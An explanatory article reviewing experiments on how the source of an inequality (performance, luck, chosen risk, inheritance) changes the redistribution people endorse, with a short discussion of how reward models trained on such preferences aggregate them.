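# How the source of inequality changes which redistribution people endorse, and what AI trained on their preferences learns from it

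## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

When people judge whether an unequal split of money is fair, they usually want to know how it came about. The *source of inequality* is whatever made one person start or end with more than another, such as effort, luck, or a position that somebody else assigned. Since around 2000, economists have studied how the source changes people's willingness to redistribute, often by having participants divide real money between strangers. These findings now matter for AI too, because developers train systems on people's votes and ratings, in at least one case to decide how a group should share its money.

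Suppose two workers do the same short task online. One gets $6 and the other gets $0, and a third person may change the split. If the $6 went to the better performer, many people think it reasonable to leave most of it there. If it went to the winner of a coin toss, an even split appeals much more. It is harder to guess what people will choose if somebody assigned one worker to a position that paid $6 and the other to a position that paid nothing, and both then did the work, because the first worker earned the wage but did nothing to get the position.

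The performance and coin-toss versions come from a real experiment. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, recruited 1,334 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and 2,000 adults in the United States and Norway to decide the workers' pay. Some of the adults learned that a lottery had picked who got the $6, and others that the more productive worker had got it. A third group also faced a lottery gap, but shrinking it cost money. In the first two groups, the options ran in whole dollars from $6/$0 through $3/$3 to $0/$6, so a person could even reverse the gap. The workers never found out who had started with the $6, so the adults did not have to consider disappointed expectations. The workers also did not know the pay in advance, so it could not have changed how hard they worked. Because the money and the options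 were the same in the lottery and productivity groups, a difference between their choices has to come from the source of the inequality.

### Where a gap can come from

A *merit-based inequality* is a gap that arose because one person performed better at a task. This definition requires less than the everyday idea of merit. The people dividing the money in the 2016 experiment knew which worker had produced more, but not how much more or what the task was. The winner may have tried harder or just had quicker fingers.

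The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of luck in a 1981 passage quoted in *Luck Egalitarianism* (Knight, 2013). *Option luck* is "a matter of how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", where the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. *Brute luck* is the outcome of all other risks. If someone buys shares and they rise, that is good option luck, while being hit by an unexpected meteorite is bad brute luck. Dworkin thought this difference determined who should get help. A gambler who loses accepted that risk in a fair exchange for the chance of winning, whereas a person who suddenly goes blind made no such exchange.

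By this test the lottery in the experiment was brute luck, because the workers had finished all their tasks before they learned what would determine their pay. If both workers had instead turned down a safe $3 each for a coin toss over the whole $6, the loser's $0 would be option luck, even though the coin and the final amounts would be the same.

Brute luck and option luck are not always easy to separate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck*, a farmer has two options, one with a 75% chance of losing the crop to cold and the other with a 70% chance of losing it to flooding. Because the farmer's choice barely changes the odds, most of the loss still looks like brute luck. Conversely, going blind may be brute luck, but the poverty that follows can count as option luck if the person could have bought suitable insurance and declined.

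An *assigned endowment* is a starting amount that a person receives, through someone else's decision or a random draw, before they act. An *assigned position* gives them a rate of pay instead of a sum. Both are brute luck if they are assigned at random. If a manager assigns them, the manager's reasons matter, because giving a position to the best candidate is different from giving it to a nephew. Unlike with a plain coin toss, people then do something with what they received, so anyone judging the final gap has to work out how much of it came from the starting point and how much from the work.

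### Who decides, and by what view of fairness

The third person in the $6 case is a *spectator*, someone who divides money between others and gains nothing from the choice. A *stakeholder* is someone whose own payoff depends on the division they choose or vote on. Researchers like spectators because a stakeholder's choice mixes fairness with self-interest. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Norwegian 15-year-olds each earned 50 kroner and then divided the combined 100 between themselves and a partner. Because both had earned the same amount, an even split was fair under every common view of fairness, so whatever a teenager kept beyond half measures self-interest. On average they kept more than half, but the result was closer to an even split than to keeping everything.

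Three views of fairness recur in this research. The *egalitarian view* is that earnings should be equal whatever produced the gap. On the *libertarian view*, earnings should stay as they fell, whether performance or luck produced them. (Libertarians in politics believe a good deal more than this, and the label covers only that one point.) The *meritocratic view* is that gaps from performance are fair and gaps from luck are not. Applied to the two workers, with the $6 worker's share first, they give these answers:

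| View | $6 went to the better performer | $6 went to the winner of a coin toss | $6 went to the worker in the better-paid position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | $3/$3 | $3/$3 | $3/$3 |
| Libertarian | $6/$0 | $6/$0 | $6/$0 |
| Meritocratic | More than $3 to the better performer | $3/$3 | $3/$3, if the assignment was random and both worked equally well |

A single choice rarely shows which view the spectator holds. A spectator who splits the coin-toss money evenly could be an egalitarian or a meritocrat, and one who leaves the better performer with all $6 could be a meritocrat or a libertarian. Researchers therefore need choices from at least two versions.

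Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians each favor a different division of earnings when output and pay rates both differ. In the formulas in Almås and colleagues' 2022 review, each person's earnings are their output times a price they do not control. Suppose one worker completes 10 items at 50 cents each and another completes 5 items at 20 cents each, so they earn $5 and $1. An egalitarian would give them $3 each. A meritocrat would divide the $6 in proportion to items completed, giving them $4 and $2. A libertarian would leave their earnings unchanged.

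The most common view varies by country. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries and found that countries differ mainly over whether inequality from luck is fair. A system that learns from people's choices will therefore learn different views of fairness from different populations.

### How an AI system learns from votes and choices

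A *preference-trained system* is an AI system that developers train to produce what people vote for, choose or rate highly. Usually, people see two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such picks to fit a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts which of two outputs people will prefer. They then adjust the main system so that its outputs score higher on the reward model, so that people do not have to judge every output. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a high reward means that the majority of people think the response is good.

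Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard model, Bradley–Terry, in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. In this model, the chance that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between the outputs' scores. If that difference is d, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). For example, if 70 of 100 people prefer $3/$3 to $6/$0 for the coin-toss pair, the even split should score about 0.85 higher, because a difference of 0.85 corresponds to a 70% chance of being preferred.

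Developers also choose how strongly training pushes a system towards high scores. If a system starts out equally likely to propose either split, a setting of 1 would lead it to propose the even split 70% of the time, matching the share of people who preferred it. A setting of 3 would raise that to about 93%, leaving the split preferred by the other 30% of people in only about 7% of outputs.

With two options, it is clear what the majority wants, but with three, "satisfying the majority" can mean different things. Suppose 51 of 100 people rank $3/$3 first, $4/$2 second and $6/$0 last, while the other 49 rank $4/$2 first, $6/$0 second and $3/$3 last. In a vote, $3/$3 beats either rival by 51 to 49. But $4/$2 gets 49 picks against $3/$3 and all 100 against $6/$0, an average of 74.5 picks per matchup, while $3/$3 averages 51. Halpern and colleagues show that, given enough data and a flexible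 enough model, standard reward fitting ranks outputs by exactly this kind of average, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The trained system would therefore favour $4/$2. Many developers instead replace the individual picks for each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the model, which puts $3/$3 first. Because the same opinions can produce either result, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference".

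AI can also be trained directly on votes. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a system to design payout rules that would win a majority vote among players with randomly assigned endowments. These voters were stakeholders because they played for real money.

### Source effects and frame effects

A person's judgement about redistribution can change with the source of the inequality or with the wording of the question. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 spectators see the coin-toss version and 70 of them split the $6 evenly. Another 100 see the better-performer version, and 30 split it evenly. The *source effect* is the share of people who equalise a luck-based gap minus the share who equalise a merit-based gap, here 40 percentage points. Now suppose a further 100 people see the coin-toss version but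 are asked how much to give to the loser, whereas the first group was asked how much to take from the winner. Every option leads to the same payments as before, but 55 people split the money evenly instead of 70. That 15-point drop is a *frame effect*, a change in judgement caused by presentation alone.

The source effect can be read as an estimate of the share of meritocrats. Almås and colleagues estimated this share in 2016 by subtracting the share of spectators who gave more to the lucky worker from the share who gave more to the productive one. In the invented example, if nobody leaves the $6 worker with less than half, this is 70 minus 30, or 40 points, which equals the source effect. The estimate describes only the group, because each spectator saw only one version.

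Framing effects are common, and expertise does not reliably protect against them. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman reported that 18% of respondents favoured radiation over surgery for lung cancer when they read survival rates, and 44% did when they read the same statistics presented as death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

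The wording of a question can also change which redistribution people endorse. In a survey described in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (FREE Policy Briefs), Colin Kuehnhanss and Bruno Heyndels asked local politicians in Flanders about payments to couples. One group said how much more a couple with a first child should receive than a childless couple, and the other said how much less the childless couple should receive. Both questions are about the same gap. The politicians asked "how much more" set it at an average of €330 a month for low-income couples and €132 for high-income couples. Those asked "how much less" set it at €178 and €368, which gave high-income couples more for having a child than low-income couples.

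A fairness target, meaning what a developer trains a system to aim for when it divides things, should not change with the wording of the question. Tversky and Kahneman's principle of *invariance* holds that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. If payouts change with the wording, whoever writes the question partly determines the payouts, and two people with identical claims can receive different amounts.

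Changing the source of inequality, by contrast, changes a fact that meritocrats treat as decisive. Egalitarians and libertarians would answer the same way regardless of the source, so not every defensible target has to pay the lottery winner and the better performer differently. But a target meant to represent a population with many meritocrats has to allow different answers in the two cases.

People can disagree about whether a change affects only the description of a policy or also the facts. *Framing and Taxation* (McCaffery and Baron, 2003) defines a frame as a purely rhetorical description of constant facts, but includes a case that is hard to classify. A tax bonus for parents is also a penalty on the childless. In one sense these are two names for one policy, yet each draws attention to a different group of people. Tversky and Kahneman's test is whether the person deciding would agree,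 on reflection, that the two descriptions fit the same problem, so two people could reach different answers.

The $6 case has the same difficulty. Suppose one spectator hears that the better performer worked hard, and another hears that the same worker has a natural gift for the task. If both spectators know that both things are true, only the emphasis differs. But if each knows only what they heard, they have learned different facts, and someone who counts natural talent as brute luck has a good reason to divide the money differently.

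## Do people accept more inequality when it was earned than when it was luck?

On average, people accept much more inequality when it was earned than when it came from luck. Most of the evidence comes from spectator experiments like the $6 case, which economists have run with American and Norwegian adults, people in 60 countries, and students at an Ivy League business school.

### How the experiment works

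The experiment has three stages, beginning with work. In the version that Almås and colleagues ran in the United States and Norway, workers signed up for a fixed $2 and the chance to earn more, depending on what they and other people did. Each then completed three short assignments, two unscrambling sentences and one recognising codes.

In the earnings stage, the researchers paired the workers at random for each assignment, which produced 2,001 pairs. They provisionally gave one member of each pair the $6, either by lottery or for doing better on the code task. They told the workers only which rule applied to them.

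In the redistribution stage, each spectator learned how one worker in a pair had come to have the $6 and chose the final split between the two. The workers received their shares a few days later. The spectators, 1,000 from each country, were roughly representative in age, gender and region. They did not know the workers' nationality, so Americans had no particular reason to feel closer to the workers than Norwegians did.

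The spectators have no stake in the outcome, so self-interest doesn't influence their choices. The real money gives them a reason to choose carefully, because a careless answer could cost someone $3. In a survey about imaginary workers, people can sound generous or tough without affecting anyone's pay.

Researchers can also study fairness with stakeholders, people whose own money is at stake. But Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* that separating stakeholders' fairness from their selfishness requires strong assumptions about the mathematical form of their preferences. Selfish people may also use any waste involved in sharing as an excuse to keep the money, which can look like a principled concern for efficiency in the data.

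Economists have traditionally explained tolerance of inequality by the efficiency cost of reducing it, so Almås and colleagues included the costly lottery, in which each dollar given to the loser took two from the winner. The winner and loser could end up with $6 and $0, $4 and $1, $2 and $2, or $0 and $3, respectively. This version can be used to compare the size of the source's effect with that of a steep cost.

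A small model connects the three versions. Let y be the share of the money that a spectator gives to the worker who started with nothing, and m the share that the spectator thinks fair. Let c be the cost of redistribution, and β the weight the spectator puts on fairness relative to avoiding waste. The spectator chooses y to make this as large as possible:

−(β/2)(y − m)² − cy

The first term penalizes departing from the fair share, and the second penalizes waste. Setting the derivative to zero gives y = m − c/β. When redistribution is free, c is zero and spectators choose what they think is fair, so a difference between the lottery and merit groups is a difference in m. If the cost does not change what people consider fair, comparing the free and costly lotteries shows how much fairness they give up to avoid waste. Libertarians give up none, because they would leave the money with the winner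 even if redistribution were free.

### What Americans and Norwegians chose

Among Americans, 53.5% split the $6 evenly when a lottery had awarded it, but only 15.3% did when the better performer had won it. In Norway the shares were 78.4% and 35.6%. Awarding the money for performance instead of by lottery lowered the share who split it evenly by about 38 percentage points in the United States and 43 in Norway.

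Almås and colleagues also measured how much inequality each spectator left, by dividing the gap between the two workers' pay by their total pay. This is a two-person version of the Gini coefficient, on which a $6/$0 split scores 1, $4/$2 scores 0.33 and $3/$3 scores 0. Replacing luck with merit raised the average score by 0.195 in the United States and 0.152 in Norway. Americans appear slightly more sensitive than Norwegians to the source of inequality on this measure and slightly less sensitive on the other, but neither difference is statistically significant.

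Americans left more inequality than Norwegians in every version, with an overall average of 0.43 against 0.24. The gap between countries was larger than the gap between political camps. Norwegian conservatives left 0.32 on average, less than the 0.40 left by Americans who were not conservative. Women left less inequality than men in both countries.

The cost of redistribution hardly changed people's choices. An even split in the costly version destroyed $2 of the $6, yet 58.1% of Americans and 76.0% of Norwegians chose it, about the same as when it was free. Average inequality rose by 0.011 in the United States and 0.049 in Norway, and neither increase was significant at the 5% level. These choices do not look utilitarian, because a utilitarian who thinks an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more would split the money evenly whether it came from luck or merit, and would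 redistribute less when doing so wasted money.

Almås and colleagues also tested whether the spectators' choices reflected a reluctance to take money from a worker who already expected it, rather than a view about fairness. In a follow-up with 1,340 new spectators, they told some of them that the workers knew who had won the lottery, and the choices barely changed. The merit effect also appeared in all the groups they had planned to examine, by politics, education and gender, although among less educated Americans it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for running many tests.

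The winner needed to show little merit, since a lead of a single code would have been enough. In a later experiment, reported in NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* (2026), more than 7,000 people in the United States saw the performance and earnings of a winner and a runner-up before deciding how much to redistribute. Many still accepted extreme differences in earnings, which suggests that many Americans would have accepted large gaps in the earlier experiment even if they had known the size of the lead.

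Spectators who left more inequality between the workers were also more likely to oppose equalising incomes in society, and this relationship was equally strong in both countries. In the follow-up, 73.4% of Americans and 68.2% of Norwegians said their view of a fair income distribution was very or moderately important to how they voted.

### How single choices reveal three fairness views

Each person chose in only one version, but the researchers assigned the versions at random, so the lottery and merit groups should contain roughly the same mix of egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians. Comparing the groups is therefore almost like comparing the same people's choices in both versions.

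Egalitarians are the easiest to count, because of the three types only they would split the money evenly when the better performer had won it. Libertarians are the ones who leave a lottery winner with the whole $6. Meritocrats take a subtraction:

share of meritocrats = share who gave more to the better performer − share who gave more to the lottery winner

In the American merit group, 15.3% of spectators split the money evenly and about 84.7% favoured the better performer. That 84.7% includes both meritocrats and people who accept gaps from luck. In the lottery group, 53.5% split the money evenly and about 46.5% favoured the winner, which only people who accept gaps from luck would do. Subtracting the second share from the first estimates the share of meritocrats, 84.7 − 46.5 = 38.2%. Almås and colleagues report a slightly lower figure, 37.5%, because the approximate shares used here include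 a few spectators who gave the loser more than half.

| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarian | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| None of these | 17.8% | 8.1% |

Meritocrats are the largest group in both the United States and Norway. The countries differ mainly in the other two groups. The United States has more than twice Norway's share of libertarians and less than half its share of egalitarians.

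The subtraction assumes that anyone who would favour a lottery winner would also favour a better performer. Each person who would favour only the lottery winner would cancel out one meritocrat, making the estimated share of meritocrats too low. With about 330 people in each group, sampling error could also easily put the estimate for either country off by six or seven percentage points.

Most of the people who fit none of the three views gave the lottery winner more than half but not everything, such as a $4/$2 split. Their choice is coherent, because someone may think a lucky winner deserves a small advantage, but none of the three views includes that opinion.

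### Sixty countries

For *Fairness Across the World*, Almås and three co-authors put a simpler version of the experiment into the 2018 Gallup World Poll. They surveyed at least 1,000 people in each country, with about 3,000 in India and more than 3,600 in China. The workers all came from the same online marketplace, and the researchers adjusted the $6 to local purchasing power. According to the study's registration, they planned for about 20,000 people in each version. They published their analysis plan before opening the data.

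Spectators now had three options instead of seven:

| Version | Leave the gap | Reduce it | Remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | $6/$0 | $4.50/$1.50 | $3/$3 |
| Better performer | $6/$0 | $4.50/$1.50 | $3/$3 |
| Lottery, costly to redistribute | $6/$0 | $3.60/$1.20 | $2/$2 |

The options score 1, 0.5 and 0 on the inequality scale in every version. Spectators could not give the loser more than the winner, but fewer than 1% of the American and Norwegian spectators had wanted to. As before, the winner lost two dollars for each dollar the loser received. The economists now called this a 50% cost, though they had earlier called it 100%.

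Rutar's *The world's inequality paradox* (2026) reports, from the published paper, that people left average inequality of 0.366 after a lottery and 0.678 when the better performer had won. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* gives 0.417 for the costly lottery, from the 2025 working paper. These averages imply that, compared with the first lottery, merit raised inequality by 85% and the cost raised it by 14%. Mercer's *Merit or luck?* (2026) gives the same percentages for the version that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in September 2026.

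The merit effect was smaller in the economists' 2020 draft (0.259 instead of 0.312), while the effect of the cost was almost identical. By either set of figures, the source of the gap mattered at least five times as much as the cost of closing it. With so many participants, the effect of the cost was clearly distinguishable from zero, which it had not been in the United States and Norway.

Rutar reports that across all 60 countries, 37% of people were meritocrats, 37% libertarians and 27% egalitarians. (The total is 101% because of rounding.) The meritocrat share is calculated as before. If 27% split the money evenly when the better performer had won, then 73% accepted that gap, and subtracting the 37% who accepted a gap from luck leaves 36%, or 37% before rounding the inputs. Libertarians here include everyone who accepted inequality from luck, whereas the earlier study counted only people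 who left the lottery winner with everything. The broader definition leaves nobody unclassified, but it also means that the global libertarian share of 37% is not directly comparable with the American 29.4%.

The disagreement over luck is greatest between Norway and China. After a lottery, a large majority of Norwegian spectators split the money evenly, while a large majority of Chinese spectators did not redistribute any of it.

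China ranked highest in acceptance of inequality due to luck in the 2020 draft, followed by Vietnam and India. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the published paper, reports that majorities in China and India oppose redistributing money gained by chance. Rutar reports the largest libertarian shares in China (71%), Vietnam (64%) and Uganda (63%). The largest meritocratic shares are in Canada (70%), Australia (68%) and Italy (65%). In an interview for Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, co-author Bertil Tungodden said that even Norway is meritocratic, not egalitarian. The earlier study supports this only weakly, since meritocrats outnumbered egalitarians in Norway by seven percentage points.

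According to Rutar, egalitarian views are somewhat more common in poorer and less individualistic countries, but the share of people who hold them varies less from place to place. In the 2020 draft, people in Bangladesh, Tanzania and Malawi left the least inequality when the better performer had won. Americans left the fourth most in that case, but ranked near the middle when a lottery had picked the winner.

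Bangladesh had the third-smallest merit effect in the draft, after India and China, but similarly small effects can reflect different preferences. Chinese spectators left a great deal of inequality in both the luck and merit versions, while Bangladeshi spectators left less earned inequality than those in any other country. A developer who saw only the difference between the two versions could not tell a population that mostly leaves gaps alone from one that often closes even earned gaps.

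It is not clear why countries differ so much. Rutar notes that the share of meritocrats is about 40 percentage points higher at the individualist end of the scale than at the collectivist end, and the share of libertarians is about 30 points lower. People in more unequal countries also tend to leave more inequality in the experiment. These are all correlations, and Tungodden told Science Norway that the researchers cannot say whether inequality makes people more accepting or acceptance keeps inequality high. He also said that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, since people in some cultures believe that nothing happens by chance.

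A separate experiment found a similar contrast when the money was for children. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes how more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to equalise rewards between two children who had done the same task. The Norwegians were far more inclined to equalise them. However, *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?* (Belguise, Huang and Mo, 2024) suggests that Chinese respondents may be reluctant to alter any split they are given.

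These experiments measure what people think is fair when they know the facts, but people rarely know the facts about real incomes. According to *Fairness Across the World*, people around the world tend to believe that luck creates more inequality than merit does. Having to rely on such beliefs helps explain why people who agree that income should reflect effort can still disagree strongly about how much inequality to accept. Cappelen and Tungodden discuss this puzzle in a September 2026 article, which Folkestad (2026) summarises in *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?*

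### Do elites choose differently?

The people who set pay and write policy may not share the public's view. Preuss and colleagues tested this with 271 MBA students at Cornell University, whom they treat as future elites because graduates of such programmes are overrepresented among American leaders. They ran the experiment at the end of mandatory classes in 2023 and 2024, which should have reduced the risk of attracting only students especially interested in fairness.

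The 880 workers, from the online platform Prolific, each spent five minutes on an encryption task. As before, one worker in each pair provisionally received $6, either for completing more encryptions or by winning a coin flip. Each student then set the pay of three pairs, in steps of 50 cents. One pair's gap came from performance and another's from a coin flip. The third pair's gap also came from a coin flip, but redistribution had the usual two-for-one cost. The students saw the pairs in random order, and the main analysis uses only their first choice to make the results comparable with studies in which people chose once.

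When a coin flip decided the winner, the students left inequality of 0.43, compared with an average of 0.29 across four representative samples of Americans. When performance decided the winner, the figures were 0.61 and 0.57. So the students accepted more inequality than the public mainly when it came from luck.

They also cared about waste. Making redistribution costly raised the inequality they left by 0.21, about as much as replacing luck with merit did. In representative American samples, this cost effect is usually too small to distinguish from zero. Preuss and colleagues found the same pattern among 167 undergraduate business students.

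Earlier research suggested something similar but was harder to interpret. In a 2015 study, Yale Law students put more weight than other people on their own payoff and on efficiency. But they were dividing money between themselves and someone else, and a later attempt to replicate the study failed. In a 2023 study, Americans in the top 5% by income or wealth were less averse to inequality than the general population.

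The Cornell experiment drew on a single university, and 67 of the 338 students who began it left before reaching the first decision. Only 56% were born in the United States. Because attitudes toward luck differ so much between countries, some of the gap between the students and the American public may reflect where the students grew up rather than their path into the elite. Preuss and colleagues argue that elite preferences may help keep American redistribution below what the average citizen wants, but the experiment cannot show how much influence these students will have.

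By the method used for the United States and Norway, 9.9% of the students were egalitarians, 22.6% were meritocrats, 23.2% were libertarians, and the remaining 44.3% fitted none of these views. Because each student made three choices, Preuss and colleagues could see that many of the unclassified students also cared where the money came from. These students, whom the researchers call "moderates", redistributed more after a coin flip than after a contest of performance, but still let the lucky winner keep some advantage. For example, a moderate might choose $4/$2 after the coin flip and $5/$1 after the contest.

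## Do people treat chosen risks, inheritance and assigned positions alike?

In the lotteries described so far, the workers could not turn the gamble down, and nobody had worked for the money they won. But much unearned money comes from risks people chose, such as investments, or from other people's work, such as an inheritance that parents may have spent decades earning. People do not treat these cases alike. Many will take money from a winning gambler to help a losing one, but not from someone who played safe. In one experiment, Americans accepted gaps created by a friend's work almost as readily as gaps created by a person's own work, but in another they were much less tolerant of gaps when the money came from parents.

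### Gamblers and people who play safe

Suppose two people can each take a sure 100 tokens or gamble on getting 300 or nothing. Both gamble, and only one wins. Someone who cares about equal opportunities would let the winner keep the 300 tokens, because both people had the same chance and took the same risk. A person who cares about equal outcomes would divide the tokens between them, because one has 300 and the other has none.

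In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) ran what they believed was the first experiment on this question. Participants chose between risky and safe options, and the researchers then paired them and pooled each pair's earnings. Participants who knew both people's choices and outcomes divided the total. Many judged fairness only by the opportunities people had, but most favoured some redistribution after seeing the outcomes. As Tinghög, Andersson and Västfjäll (2017) explain in *Are Individuals Luck Egalitarians?*, most were willing to redistribute between lucky and unlucky risk-takers, but not between a risk-taker and someone who had chosen the safe option. The pattern was similar for participants dividing their own pair's earnings (stakeholders) and those dividing other people's (spectators).

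Cappelen and his co-authors call this position *choice egalitarianism*. Choice egalitarians hold people responsible for deciding to gamble, but not for how the gamble turns out. Their position differs from Dworkin's view, on which a losing gambler has no claim on the winner.

Bortolotti, Kölle and colleagues (2025), in *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution*, used the 100-token choice above. Their 353 spectators, students in Cologne, divided the earnings of pairs of American online workers. The researchers sorted the spectators with a clustering method, which groups people whose choices are similar without defining the groups in advance. Four main groups emerged:

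| Group | Winner has 300, loser has 0 | Safe player has 100, loser has 0 | Winner has 300, safe player has 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarians (80 people) | Leave the gap | Leave the gap | Leave the gap |
| Egalitarians (64) | Equalise | Equalise | Equalise |
| Choice egalitarians (101) | Equalise | Leave the gap | Leave the gap |
| "Insurers" (79) | Compensate the loser | Compensate the loser | Leave the gap |

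The other 29 spectators chose more erratically. Unlike choice egalitarians, insurers will take money from someone who played safe to help someone who gambled and lost. Insurers had not appeared as a separate group in earlier work.

The group sizes combine three versions of the experiment. In the first, chance decided the gamble and the result affected only the gambler. In the second, chance still decided it, but a third person also received money. In the third, that person decided it by either splitting 600 tokens evenly with the gambler or keeping them all. Average inequality started at 0.83 in each version, and spectators reduced it to 0.52, 0.48 and 0.41 respectively. The first two figures are not statistically distinguishable, but the third is significantly lower than both. Insurers were the largest group in the third version, at 32%. So spectators were more willing to help a gambler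 who lost because another person kept the tokens than one who lost to chance, even though both had chosen the risk and ended up with nothing.

### What if nobody could refuse the gamble?

Tinghög and colleagues compared option luck with brute luck directly by keeping the gamble the same and changing only whether people could decline it. All 126 participants, students at Linköping University in Sweden, faced a coin toss for 150 kronor or nothing, but those in the option-luck group could take a safe 50 kronor instead. Before the toss, each student said how they would share an extra 100 kronor with an anonymous partner who won, and with one who lost.

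On average, students gave losers 25 kronor more than winners in the brute-luck group, but only 11 kronor more in the option-luck group. The difference between these two gaps was statistically significant, although neither the option-luck group's smaller gifts to losers nor its larger gifts to winners was significant on its own.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with about 100 people who took no part in the coin toss. The extra help for losers was 23 kronor under brute luck and 15 under option luck, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). But the results of the two experiments did not differ significantly, so this does not show that uninvolved people ignore the distinction. These people were also not true spectators, since they were dividing the 100 kronor between themselves and their partner. When the two experiments are combined, being able to decline the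 gamble roughly halved the extra help for losers, from 24 kronor to 12.5.

People often face both kinds of luck at once. In *Luck, choice and responsibility* (Mollerstrom, Reme and Sørensen, 2015), spectators judged pairs of people who could insure themselves against some bad outcomes but not others. For each of 11 possible scenarios, a spectator either equalised the pair's earnings or left them alone. Some spectators always equalised, some never did, and many did so only in some scenarios.

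A luck egalitarian, who thinks society should make up for brute luck but not option luck, would compensate anyone who suffered a loss they could not have insured against. Mollerstrom and colleagues found that the spectators in the middle did not always do so, and made compensation depend on how the person had handled the risk they could control, even though the two risks were independent. Tinghög and colleagues compare this to holding smokers more responsible than non-smokers for an illness that smoking did not cause.

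People can also hold others responsible for choices that gave them little real control. *Choice and personal responsibility* (Cappelen, Fest and colleagues, 2018) reports strong evidence that they do this when a choice was forced or existed in name only. People who reason this way might blame the farmer in the earlier example for losing the crop.

### When somebody else earned the money

Freyer and Guenther (2025), in *Passive inequality and the dilemma of meritocracy*, argue that inherited money presents meritocrats with a dilemma. If one parent works harder than another, it seems fair that the first has more to give. But it seems unfair that one child gets more when neither child did any of the work. A meritocrat has to accept one unfairness or the other.

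They express it with a weight, α, which is how much a meritocrat cares about fairness to the workers compared with fairness to the recipients. If w is the share that one worker's effort merits, the meritocrat would give that worker's recipient this share:

αw + (1 − α)/2

For example, suppose one worker completes 10 tasks and another completes 30, and $10 is split between their two friends. Fairness to the workers would give the friends $2.50 and $7.50, while fairness to the friends would give them $5 each. A meritocrat who weighted both equally would choose $3.75 and $6.25.

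Freyer and Guenther tested this with 543 American spectators and workers recruited through the University of Bonn. Workers moved on-screen sliders to their midpoints, a task easy enough that output depended on time and effort rather than ability. In the effort versions, workers could do up to 40 tasks, and $10 was initially divided in proportion to the tasks completed. In the luck versions, everyone did 20 tasks and a random draw set the initial division. The money went either to the workers or to real-life friends they had nominated. Every spectator judged all four combinations.

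Spectators closed about 80% of the gap between workers when a random draw had produced it. They closed about 5% of the gap when it came from the workers' own efforts, and 8% when it came from the efforts of friends who had passed on their earnings. For the $2.50/$7.50 split, these averages would leave the worse-off person with about $4.50, $2.63 and $2.70, respectively. So when the money went to friends, spectators still gave nearly all the weight to the workers' efforts, even though the recipients had done nothing. Based on their choices about workers' own earnings, 76% of spectators were meritocrats, but only 3% of all spectators switched from meritocratic to egalitarian choices when the money went to friends.

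Twenty-five spectators discussed the dilemma in their written explanations, and most of them argued that the workers were entitled to what they had earned but neither friend was entitled to anything. Spectators who thought that workers strongly preferred their own friends also redistributed less of the money that workers had earned for those friends. They may have been trying to respect the workers' wishes, but this is only a correlation.

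### Transfers from parents in the United States and China

Americans were much less accepting when the money came from parents in an experiment by Lu (2024), in *Silver Spoons and Scales of Justice*. The workers were students at a Chinese university, and one parent of each student also took part remotely. A worker could receive 6 points by performing above the median, by winning a lottery or as a transfer from a parent. Parents who performed well or won a lottery got 15 points and could pass on 6, which three-quarters of them did. More than 2,700 spectators in each country then divided the points, with each spectator randomly assigned to one version. When one worker had 6 points and the other had none, they left these average shares with the first worker:

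| Where the 6 points came from | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's performance | 84% | 81% |
| The worker's luck | 75% | 76% |
| A parent who performed well | 71% | 77% |
| A parent who was lucky | 67% | 75% |

Americans accepted less inequality when it came from a successful parent's transfer than when it came from the worker's own success, and they accepted even less when the parent had been lucky. They also accepted slightly less inequality from a successful parent's transfer than from the worker's own luck, but that difference was not consistently significant. Chinese spectators did not distinguish significantly between successful and lucky parents. They accepted somewhat less inequality from a successful parent's transfer than from the worker's own success, but this difference mostly disappeared when Lu weighted the sample to match the Chinese population.

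Whether the parents had decided to help made little difference. In two further versions where the transfer was automatic, Americans left 74% with the worker whose parent had performed well and 69% with the one whose parent had been lucky. Chinese participants left 77% and 75%. Lu concludes that people react mainly to some parents having money to give while others do not.

On Freyer and Guenther's scale, Lu's Americans closed about 58% of the gap when a parent had earned the money. The figure was 8% in Freyer and Guenther's experiment, where a friend had earned it. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Freyer and Guenther's workers earned money for their friends and kept none of it, so taking it away would have undone the purpose of their work. Lu's successful parents kept at least 9 of their 15 points, and parents who earned nothing could not help their children.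 The friends' money also reflected effort on an easy task, whereas the parents had to outperform other people.

Lu describes an experiment by Bhattacharya and Mollerstrom in which parents worked only for their children. Americans accepted gaps from inherited merit less than gaps from a parent's own merit, but more than gaps from a parent's own luck. Freyer and Guenther suggest that a close relationship is crucial, because they read two earlier experiments with strangers as finding results close to those for luck. But Lu reads one of them as finding no significant difference between earned and passed-on money, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

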